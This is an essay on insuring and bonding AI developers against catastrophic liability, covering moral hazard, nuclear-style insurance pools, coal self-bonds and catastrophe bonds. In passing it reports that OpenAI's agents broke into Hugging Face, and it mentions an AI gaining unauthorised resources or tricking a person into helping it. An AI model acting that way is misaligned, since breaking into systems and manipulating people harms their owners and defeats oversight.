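In the $100 billion example, the developer declined to spend $4 billion on safeguards that would have cut its risk from 10% to 5%. It had only $30 billion to lose, so the safeguards would have reduced its expected loss by $1.5 billion.

If the developer had to hold a policy that paid the full $100 billion, an insurer charging just enough to cover its expected claims would want $10 billion without the safeguards and $5 billion with them. The developer would buy the safeguards, because they cost $4 billion and cut its premium by $5 billion. The policy would also correct its choice of projects, because the least a project must earn to be worth the risk to the developer would rise from $3 billion to $9 billion, which is also the minimum for society.

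This works only if the insurer can see the safeguards. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium with or without them, so the developer saves nothing by installing them. Because the insurer bears the loss, the developer then has less incentive to take care than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer would expect the developer to skip the safeguards and would charge $10 billion, which would at least stop a project that earned only $6 billion.

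An insurer can limit moral hazard by making the developer pay the first part of any loss. If the developer pays the first $30 billion and the policy covers the other $70 billion, an uninspected developer has the same $1.5 billion incentive as before, and victims still get full compensation. Shavell concluded in a 2005 article that compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe that care, but may do harm if they can't.

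The size of the policy matters as much as what the insurer can see. The table shows how much the developer would save, in billions of dollars, by installing the safeguards. They are worth buying only if they save the developer more than $4 billion.

| Size of policy | Insurer can check the safeguards | Insurer can't check |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $20 billion | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| $50 billion | 4.0 | 1.5 |
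| Full $100 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

The $20 billion row is the realistic one, since Trout thought insurers could cover at most that much for a single company. With a policy of that size, even a perfectly informed insurer couldn't persuade this developer to buy the safeguards. Insurance works much better for smaller disasters. If the harm were $20 billion, the policy would cover all of it, and even a start-up with almost no assets would pay the full expected cost through its premium.

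### Why developers don't buy enough cover themselves

Without insurance, the developer expects to lose only $3 billion, while full cover would cost it $10 billion. Most of that premium would pay for compensation that the developer could not otherwise afford, so its owners have no financial reason to buy full cover.

A smaller policy is an even worse deal for the owners. If they paid $5 billion for $50 billion of cover, the developer would still owe the other $50 billion after the accident, which would take all of its $30 billion. The owners would get nothing for their premium unless the cover exceeded $70 billion. Shavell showed in 1986 that companies with few assets relative to the harm they could cause may therefore buy no liability insurance.

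The richest developers have a different reason not to buy catastrophe insurance. Alphabet could pay a $20 billion claim itself, so it has little need to pay an insurer to take the risk. Companies still buy smaller policies because customers and lenders ask for them and insurers are good at handling routine claims. But neither the poorest nor the richest developers would choose to insure fully against a catastrophe, which is the basic argument for compulsory insurance.

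### What victims could collect from a bankrupt developer's insurer

A policyholder's bankruptcy ordinarily doesn't release its insurer. Standard liability policies include a term confirming this, and New York is among the states that require one. Cancelling the company's debt doesn't release the insurer, because section 524(e) of the Bankruptcy Code preserves other parties' liability for the same debt. Courts therefore often let victims keep suing a bankrupt company in name only, to establish what it owed, and then collect from the insurer. In New York, a victim whose judgment has gone unpaid for 30 days can sue the insurer directly. Most states don't let victims sue the insurer before they have a judgment.

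Insurance pays only up to the policy's limit, and some policies deduct the cost of defending lawsuits from that limit. If a developer had $300 million of cover under such a policy and spent $1 million defending each of 200 lawsuits, only $100 million would be left for the people who won.

Many corporate policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. A bankrupt developer that stopped paying premiums would usually have no cover for victims who discovered their injuries two years later, unless it had paid for an extension. That would leave out many victims of open-weight models.

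Insurers also dispute whether a policy covers the event. According to CSIS, the drug company Merck fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which the insurers said fell under an exclusion for acts of war. The parties settled in January 2024. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a group of security chiefs advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user", since a definition limited to employees and contractors might not include a rogue agent.

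An insurer may also refuse to pay because the policyholder lied in its application, or because a bankrupt policyholder never paid the part of the loss it had agreed to bear. A law that makes insurance compulsory can close these gaps by forbidding certain exclusions, requiring insurers to pay defense costs in addition to the policy limit, and letting victims collect regardless of what the developer did wrong. A law that only required developers to "carry insurance" might do little for victims.

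### What insurers were selling in 2026

Insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the US industry, issued templates that exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in a complaint. Some insurers, such as AIG, have obtained permission to exclude AI but have no current plan to do so.

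Other policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue about coverage after a loss. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that insurers had no common standard. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

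A few specialists do sell AI cover, mostly to businesses that use AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Demand has been slower than one might expect. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that businesses recognize the risk, but that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, expects it to be harder to get them to budget for cover.

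Developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover what they might owe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered "self-insuring" by setting aside investors' money. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they insure.

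A well-funded captive insurer could be better for victims than nothing. If it held $5 billion that it could spend only on covered claims, chip suppliers and other creditors would have trouble reaching that money in the developer's bankruptcy. But the developer would decide how much to put in and what the policy excluded, and nobody independent would check its safeguards.

Whether insurers will ever want this business is disputed. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. One was the maximum possible loss, because a single faulty model could injure thousands of policyholders' customers at once. It failed another because insurers know much less than policyholders about how policyholders use AI.

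In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that such concerns will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny market to a $16.6 billion one in the United States. That seems plausible for lawsuits over bad advice or biased hiring software, but the comparison is much less reassuring for catastrophes, which cyber insurers still largely exclude, according to Trout.

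Legal uncertainty also makes AI hard to insure. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, has argued that manufacturers and insurers of self-driving cars struggle to price risk when they don't know how courts will assign liability. Clearer liability rules would help, but they wouldn't reduce the damage from a catastrophe.

CSIS made four proposals in September 2026 to revive the market:

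- The government would run a database of AI incidents, partly anonymous, so that insurers had losses to study.
- State and federal officials would agree on how broad exclusions should be, and insurers would have to declare by a deadline whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Washington would prepare to cover part of a catastrophic loss, above a layer that the industry paid for itself.
- Governments would license independent organizations to verify AI companies' safeguards.

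None of these would require developers to buy insurance. The fourth bears most directly on the incentive problem, because verification raises the saving in the $100 billion example from nothing to $5 billion. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS research. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on them would still have its own money at risk. Connecticut has authorized a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers from July 2027.

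### How the Price-Anderson Act insures nuclear plants

The main precedent for compulsory catastrophe insurance is the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed it in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power plants at a price that utilities could pay. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require similar insurance from AI companies. The act provides money in layers:

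1. Each large nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, an organization through which many insurers pool their capacity, provides it.
2. If an accident costs more than that, every large reactor's operator must contribute to a pool, no matter whose reactor failed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put this layer at about $13 billion. Since an inflation adjustment in 2023, the maximum has been about $158 million per reactor, which comes to roughly $15 billion for about 95 reactors, before a surcharge for legal costs.
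3. The operators' liability stops there. Congress has promised to consider what else victims need, but it hasn't committed a fixed sum.

The act also concentrates liability on the operator. Victims can still sue a company that supplied a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance pays on the supplier's behalf, so dozens of suppliers don't need catastrophe cover of their own and insurers can put all their capacity into a single policy. After a serious accident, the operator also gives up most of its defenses, so victims don't have to prove that it was careless.

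These features would help with almost every problem that victims face in a bankruptcy. The money doesn't depend on the operator's assets, and it is reserved for accident claims, so the operator's lenders and suppliers can't compete for it.

But operators contribute to the industry pool after the accident, and no more than about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount could take over six years. The pool is also untested. The worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, which the first layer easily covered.

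CSIS doubts that the act would transfer neatly to AI. Reactors are few and have known locations and a single regulator, whereas thousands of businesses use each major AI model. This is a strong objection to covering every business that uses AI, but a weaker one to covering only the companies that train the most capable models, of which there are only a handful.

With only six developers to share it, a $15 billion pool would cost each of them $2.5 billion, about sixteen times the maximum for a reactor. The developers might also run short of money at the same time, because an AI disaster could frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry. After a nuclear accident, people still need electricity.

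Trout proposed an AI version in 2024. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable for it. Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect to whatever the company owns, but Trout would set the cap well above that and require insurance, which would leave victims better off than they are now.

He also suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work rather than take more care, because further spending on safety would achieve little at that point. This is hard to accept for the largest disasters. With a $200 billion cap, a developer would take into account only about one-eightieth of the harm from a $16 trillion pandemic. If more spending on safety could reduce the chance of such a pandemic even slightly, the developer would spend far too little.

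### Cyber insurance and the problem of seeing care

The theory requires insurers to know which developers are careful, but experience with cyber insurance suggests they might not find out. In 2012, the US government brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Many people hoped insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them.

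Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurers mostly failed to get their customers to improve security. Insurers rely on questionnaires, but a company that encrypts its data badly can still truthfully answer that it encrypts it. Most insurers set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same. Insurers didn't gather good data on incidents, partly because victims' lawyers might obtain the reports. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they raised premiums sharply.

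Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because the technology changes quickly and even its developers don't agree on how to make it safe. They want regulators to require testing and incident reports in advance. In the $100 billion example, they think AI insurers would be in the table's right-hand column.

By contrast, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by the OECD, treats the questionnaires and discounts as a major reason that businesses improved their security. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is stronger because they explain why a good answer on a form may not mean good security. Still, some insurers have refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, which probably did some good even if nobody checked every account.

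Trout accepts that insurers will find it difficult to price each developer's risk. One of his two replies is that even a crude premium makes a risky activity more expensive, as the $10 billion premium did for the $6 billion project. The added expense matters if the race between developers mainly leads them to release too much too soon.

Trout's other reply is that insurers can do far better at making customers safer in a market like nuclear power. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers, and a rival can undercut an insurer that spends money on safety. American Nuclear Insurers has few customers and little competition, so detailed inspections are worth the cost. Its engineers regularly inspect plants, and the results affect each plant's premium. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, requires its members to join the industry's safety institute. After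 one utility ignored its warnings, the institute pushed out the company's top executives by taking the warnings to the board and the federal regulator.

Insurers are only partly responsible for nuclear safety, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects the plants and can shut them down. Engineers also understand reactor failures much better than anyone understands AI model failures. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS, found that insurers couldn't evaluate the most advanced models because developers restrict access to them and the public tests have become too easy. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary scores from their classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which would help somewhat.

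A single specialist insurer might resist safety improvements. When victims must prove negligence, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do. An insurer that covered every major developer could keep its payouts down by keeping that standard low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer saves money only by reducing harm or fighting claims.

### How much cover, and who would provide it?

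Trout warns against requiring many AI companies to carry, say, $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the routine business, exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and do little to investigate catastrophic risks. The largest companies would use their own captive insurers.

He recommends instead that the few developers at the frontier each carry at least $2 billion of insurance for specific catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer couldn't exclude those events, would need a strong credit rating and couldn't be the developer's own subsidiary. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so under his proposal the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they didn't, the government would force insurance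 companies to provide the cover jointly.

Trout's employer, AIUC, would gain from laws that make AI insurance normal. But AIUC did not fund the research, and Trout would most like to see an insurer owned by the developers.

The amounts are still very small compared with a catastrophe.

| Cover | Amount | Share of a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla's maximum per customer | $25 million | 0.025% |
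| AIUC's maximum per customer | $50 million | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | $300 million | 0.3% |
| One nuclear site's own insurance | $500 million | 0.5% |
| Trout's proposed minimum | $2 billion | 2% |
| Nuclear industry's pool | About $15 billion | 15% |
| Trout's estimate of the most available to one company | $20 billion | 20% |

In the $100 billion example, a $2 billion policy would raise the amount the developer saves by adopting the safeguards from $1.5 billion to $1.6 billion, still far below their $4 billion cost. So the premium under Trout's mandate would add little incentive to adopt them. The mandate's value would have to come from creating an insurer with the staff, inspection rights and financial stake to insist on particular safeguards. That fits his view that inability to pay isn't the main reason developers are careless, but it makes the insurer's competence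 even more important.

A large developer could easily afford the premium. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate. The same premium would have been nearly seven times Mistral's revenue when Trout wrote. He would therefore exempt small developers or scale their cover to their activity, which makes commercial sense but leaves out the companies least able to pay damages.

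Weil has proposed requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A model that gave substantial help to someone making a pathogen would need far more insurance than one that wrote poor code, regardless of its developer's wealth. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a 2024 report that Weil co-wrote, also recommended compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

Capability is a better guide to possible harm than revenue, and Weil's rule could cover a small open-weight developer that Trout's would miss. But the required coverage could easily exceed what insurers would sell, and the rule would then work as a ban. Trout thinks that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". Someone who believes that a model too dangerous to insure is too dangerous to release would consider the ban the right result. Either way, insurance would not compensate victims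 for harms beyond insurers' capacity, and for those Weil relies on extra damages for near misses.

Developers could get some additional cover from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The investors put up the full amount in advance, so the money would be safe if the developer went bankrupt. This also makes the bonds expensive, and Trout and colleagues estimate that they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

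### What lawmakers have proposed

Lawmakers have mostly chosen tools other than compulsory insurance. California's S.B. 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law doesn't focus on liability, unlike the bill the governor vetoed a year earlier. The full title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting.

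Two proposals from 2026 would change liability for catastrophes in opposite ways. An Illinois bill would shield frontier developers from civil liability for catastrophes, including events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI backed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for disasters of about the same size. It would also hold a developer that publishes a model's weights responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

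The institute's summary of its bill lists no insurance requirement. Strict liability would help more victims win their claims, but they would be claiming against the same assets. If a small open-weight developer owed $100 billion under the bill, its victims could expect to recover almost nothing unless another developer shared the liability and could pay.

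## Would bonds or minimum capital rules work better?

Where insurance falls short, a regulator could require developers to set money aside before they release a dangerous model. US oil drillers and coal miners already face similar rules, meant to ensure that old wells are plugged and mined land is restored even if the operator goes bankrupt. The history of these rules suggests they can push careless operators out of an industry but protect the public poorly when the company keeps the money itself.

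### Who holds the money

With a surety bond, a company pays a surety, usually an insurer, to guarantee that it will meet an obligation. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that if a mine operator doesn't restore the land, the surety pays the bond amount to the regulator or, with the regulator's permission, does the work. Unlike an ordinary insurer, a surety can demand repayment from the company, so it often asks for collateral. For an AI developer, the surety could agree to pay a fixed amount to a victims' fund if the developer failed to pay a judgment.

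A letter of credit is a similar promise from a bank. The bank must pay once the beneficiary presents the right documents, even if the company disputes the underlying claim. Mondaq's *Exploring the Boundaries of the Independence Principle* explains that the letter is therefore not part of the bankrupt company's estate, and that the automatic stay generally doesn't stop the beneficiary from collecting. In a case digested by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a court reasoned that the bank pays with its own money. That reasoning doesn't cover any collateral the company gave the bank. Any money drawn beyond what is owed may go back to the estate, as a Virginia bankruptcy judge held in another case digested by ICC. If a regulator drew $20 billion and victims were owed only $15 billion, other creditors could probably claim the remaining $5 billion.

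Surety bonds are nearly as safe as letters of credit. In *Big Idea Productions*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the proceeds of a surety bond did not belong to the bankruptcy estate and were not available to other unsecured creditors. But in a case summarized in a third ICC digest, an appeals court remarked that performance bonds, which guarantee that a company will finish a job, generally are estate property. A regulator could avoid this argument by requiring letters of credit.

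A developer could also put cash into an escrow account or trust that someone independent manages for future victims. Its other creditors could then reach only what the victims did not need. Even when a bankrupt company is itself the trustee, it holds only legal title, and the real interest belongs to the beneficiaries, according to the law firm Wright, Constable & Skeen's *Trust Funds and Property of the Debtor's Estate in Bankruptcy*. But an account labeled "safety reserve" that the developer can spend as it likes is still ordinary cash. If the developer funded a trust for people it had already harmed and filed for bankruptcy within 90 days, the bankruptcy trustee could probably take the money back for all creditors.

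A minimum capital rule requires a company to own a certain amount more than it owes. The company holds the money, and in bankruptcy every creditor shares it in the usual order.

The liquidated developer in the earlier creditor-ranking example had $100 billion of assets, owed its victims $300 billion, and paid them 17.6 cents on the dollar. The table shows how much more the victims would have collected if a rule had required $20 billion of protection.

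| Protection | Who holds the money | Who collects after a default | Extra for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital that the developer already had | Developer | All creditors, by rank | Nothing |
| Trust filled from the developer's cash | Independent trustee | Victims | About $5 billion |
| Surety bond or letter of credit, fully collateralized | Surety or bank | Victims | About $5 billion |
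| Surety bond or letter of credit, no collateral | Surety or bank | Victims | At least $16 billion |

The trust helps victims mainly at the expense of suppliers and noteholders, because it uses money the developer already had. An uncollateralized bond brings in new money, most of which the surety loses. A surety that thought a developer might fail would therefore demand collateral, which would reduce the benefit to victims but give the owners more to lose. The capital rule looks better if it forces owners to put in $20 billion they would otherwise have kept out of the company, because victims would then collect about $14 billion more.

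### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence that such rules change behavior comes from oil and gas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studied a Texas law, passed in June 2001, that made it harder for operators to avoid clean-up costs through bankruptcy. An operator could comply with a single bond covering all its wells. According to the state legislature's House Research Organization, the bond was $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

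The rule took effect for each operator when its annual license came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare the output of operators that had just posted a bond with that of operators not yet subject to the rule. Boomhower also used oil and gas producers in Louisiana to check whether a national change, such as a shift in oil prices, explained the results.

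Boomhower's online appendix reports that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of operators, each with revenue below about $27,000 a year, left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. Output by the smaller four-fifths fell by around 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

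The environmental gains were large:

- Departing operators had been leaving about 16 orphan wells a month, meaning unplugged wells with nobody to pay for them. After the rule they left about 3.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%.
- Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by about 69% relative to the amount of drilling. The comparison with Louisiana puts the fall at 51%, so the exact size is uncertain.

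*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the drop in violations came from small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. This fits the idea that companies with little to lose had been taking less care.

Texas achieved this with bonds that covered only a fraction of the clean-up cost. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, told state legislators that a $25,000 bond came to about $2,500 a well, while plugging one cost $23,000 on average. The bond money was too small to explain most of the improvement. More likely, sureties checked operators' finances and safety records before signing, and those with the worst records could not get affordable terms. An AI surety could do the same only if it could tell a careful developer from a careless one, which insurers already find difficult.

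When bonds are low, larger companies can still avoid the cost of plugging an old well by selling it to someone who will never plug it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and plugging was especially unlikely for wells that ended up with small companies. An AI developer could likewise sell a risky model to a thinly funded company. To prevent this, a bond rule would have to require the same bond from whoever operated the model or published its weights.

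Governments have also been slow to raise bond amounts. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that state bond requirements fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, reports that federal minimum bonds for oil and gas went more than 60 years without an adjustment. The government raised them in 2024 and proposed in June 2026 to reverse the increase. A fixed dollar amount for AI could become outdated much faster, even before the rule took effect, because AI capabilities change every few months.

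### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

US law requires coal companies to guarantee that they can restore the land they mine. States may accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, but the conditions for using one amount in practice to a minimum capital rule. The company needs a record of solvency. It also needs a credit rating of A or better, at least $10 million of net worth, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds cannot exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth.

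Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest US coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy. They held a combined $2.3 billion of self-bonds, according to *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding* (Cohn 2018), a report for a network of community groups that wants to abolish the practice. The financial tests for self-bonding had failed to screen these companies out.

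Accounts can overstate what a company is worth when its whole industry is in trouble. After its bankruptcy, Peabody cut the stated value of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion. Peabody and Arch had also used subsidiaries as guarantors. The subsidiaries passed the tests on paper, but they had pledged themselves as collateral for their parents' debts, so they went bankrupt on the same day as their parents.

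Regulators could have ordered the companies to replace their self-bonds earlier. But a struggling company has to use scarce cash as collateral for a new bond, so the order can bankrupt it. Alpha cited such moves by Wyoming and West Virginia when it filed for bankruptcy.

The coal companies kept mining during bankruptcy, and they could threaten to liquidate and leave the public to pay for the whole cleanup. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Coal Mine Companies Should Cover Full Cleanup* (2016) reported that Wyoming settled for $75 million to cover more than $450 million of Arch's self-bonds, and for $61 million to cover $411 million of Alpha's.

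The outcome was better than those figures suggest. Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy* (2016) reported that Arch had argued in court that replacing its self-bonds would strain its cash, but agreed to do so to leave bankruptcy. Peabody also agreed. Contura, a new company that took over some of Alpha's best mines, replaced the Wyoming self-bonds. Insurance Journal's *Alpha Natural Resources Reaches Deal with U.S. to Exit Bankruptcy, Clean-Up Mines* (2016) quoted the Interior Department as saying that Alpha's deal would end self-bonding there too, although Sierra Club's *Coal-Country Scam* reported that Alpha would go on using self-bonds elsewhere. By Cohn's count, self-bonds in four western states fell from $2.6 billion in 2015 to $577 million in 2018. Surety bonds made up most of the difference, and where companies disclosed the terms, sureties wanted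 collateral worth between 5.5% and 45% of the bond.

The public avoided most of the cost because the mines were still worth running. An AI developer whose customers had left after a disaster might have nothing to reorganize. A capital test that counted the developer's market value would be a poor guide to whether it could pay, since the disaster could wipe out most of that value. A test that counted only cash and government bonds would be much safer, though the company could still spend the money once it was in distress. GAO asked Congress in 2018 to end self-bonding for coal and noted that Congress had not done so by February 2026.

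### A catastrophe bond for AI

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose raising the money from investors instead, through bonds modelled on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could gain from a market in these bonds.

The developer would set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to sell bonds to investors and hold their money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If an event met the bond's definition of a catastrophe, called the trigger, the vehicle would release some or all of the money and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended.

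Whether this money stays out of the developer's bankruptcy depends on who receives the payout. Insurers that sponsor hurricane bonds collect the money themselves. If an AI developer did the same, the payout could end up in its bankruptcy estate, so the bond should pay a victims' trust directly.

Reti and Weil estimate the bonds' price from an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors in novel risks want a premium of several times the expected loss added to it, and a multiple of four to six gives a coupon of 10–14%. Reti and Weil then assume that five leading developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The combined $50 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds, and they think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

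The $10 million figure is very low. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than an hour and a half. The amount investors will supply is probably the tighter limit. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI catastrophe would also hit technology shares, so bondholders would lose money just as their other investments fell. They suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks, but that would add to the cost. Even $5 billion in bonds would cover only 5% of a $100 billion disaster.

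The coupon is also supposed to make developers safer by rising or falling with an independent index of each developer's safety practices. But if one developer sponsored a whole $500 million bond, cutting the coupon from 14% to 10% would save it only $20 million a year. That would pay for some extra testing but not for safeguards costing billions.

### Defining the trigger

Reti and Weil describe several kinds of trigger for a bond's payout. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate, but victims might wait years for payment. If the developer went bankrupt, the automatic stay would pause lawsuits against it and lengthen the wait, so the bond would also need to accept a bankruptcy court's estimate of the claims.

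A parametric trigger uses an event that someone can measure quickly, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. Such a trigger could fire when little harm had occurred. OpenAI's agents might have set one off when they broke into Hugging Face. It also would not fire if a person used a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen and caused a disaster, because the AI system itself would not have gained unauthorized access to anything.

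A bond with an index trigger would pay out once the industry's total AI-related losses passed a set amount. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, though someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. A careful developer's bond could also pay for a disaster caused by a careless rival. One reader of the article asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, or if systems from several developers acted together. Another thought that after the worst catastrophes there would be no courts or measurements left.

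The most workable trigger would probably combine a threshold for deaths or property damage, both of which officials already count, with a finding by a named body that a particular model contributed substantially to the harm. Reti and Weil suggest a similar compromise, in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. Investors would want a higher return under this arrangement because their money could be held for years.

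Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a similar bond for the misbehavior of present-day systems and expect investors' scrutiny to raise the cost of capital for riskier developers. Such scrutiny may work for pricing, but it is a poor way to choose triggers. A trigger that almost never fires lowers the developer's coupon and protects the investors' money. It harms future victims, who have no part in the negotiation, so a regulator would have to set the trigger's wording.

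People also disagree about whether investors can price the risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened, as AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes.

### What the protection would cost

A developer cannot use cash held in a trust to buy chips or pay researchers. If its investors expect to earn 10% a year and the trust earns 4%, a $20 billion trust costs them $1.2 billion a year. A catastrophe bond of the same size with a 12% coupon would cost $2.4 billion a year, but the bondholders would bear the loss after a disaster.

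Separate funds for each developer are also wasteful when disasters are rare. If ten developers each set aside $20 billion, a disaster caused by one of them could draw on only $20 billion of the $200 billion total. Insurance needs less money because one pool can cover many policyholders. Separate funds are less wasteful for plugging oil wells, because every well will eventually need plugging and nearly all the money will be used.

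Guarantees for coal mine cleanup were often too small, even though engineers can estimate the work. GAO counted more than 450 guarantees forfeited between 2007 and 2016. The money was enough in 52% of cases and too little in 22%, and regulators did not yet know about the rest. Unexpected pollution was one reason for the shortfalls. A regulator setting a bond for an AI disaster would have to guess far more.

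Small developers would have the most trouble complying. A surety would want Mistral to put up nearly the full amount of a $2 billion bond as collateral, more than sixty times the annual revenue Trout reported for the company. In Texas, the exit of small operators was mostly beneficial because those with the worst records left and others could take over their wells. But a small AI developer might be careful and still fail to find a surety. Requiring bonds only for models with dangerous capabilities would spare most small companies. It would still stop some of them from publishing weights, and it would do nothing about models already downloaded or released by foreign developers.

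Bonds would work better for the predictable costs of an AI developer's bankruptcy than for the damage from the disaster. Somebody would have to guard the model's weights against theft, preserve the logs that identify victims, and monitor customers' use of the model until it went offline. A bankrupt company might run out of money for this within weeks. Without a bond, whatever it did spend would leave less for victims, because the costs of the bankruptcy case are paid before their claims. A regulator could estimate the cost of a year of this work reasonably well, and even a bond for a few hundred million dollars might cover it.

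## Could the loss be shifted to lenders, shareholders or rivals, or charged in advance?

Insurance and bonds might raise a few billion dollars for one developer's victims, which would leave most of the damage from a $100 billion disaster uncompensated. Legal scholars have proposed collecting more from the developer's lenders, shareholders or competitors. Gabriel Weil would instead charge the developer earlier, after a smaller accident that reveals how dangerous its system is, while the company still has money.

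### Paying victims before lenders

In the earlier example of a liquidated developer with $100 billion of assets, secured lenders collected in full, and victims with claims of $300 billion received 17.6 cents on the dollar. If the law paid victims next after the $5 billion of case costs, they would share $95 billion and receive 31.7 cents. About half of the extra $42 billion would come from the lenders, who would lose all $20 billion of their loans, and half from the compute suppliers and noteholders. (Another $1 billion would come from priority debts such as unpaid wages, which a real statute would probably protect.)

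Supporters of this rule point out that banks, unlike accident victims, choose their borrowers and could ask about safety before lending. But a bank with good collateral is repaid however many people the borrower hurts, so it has little reason to ask. LoPucki therefore argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that people who never chose to become creditors should rank ahead of those who did, including those with collateral.

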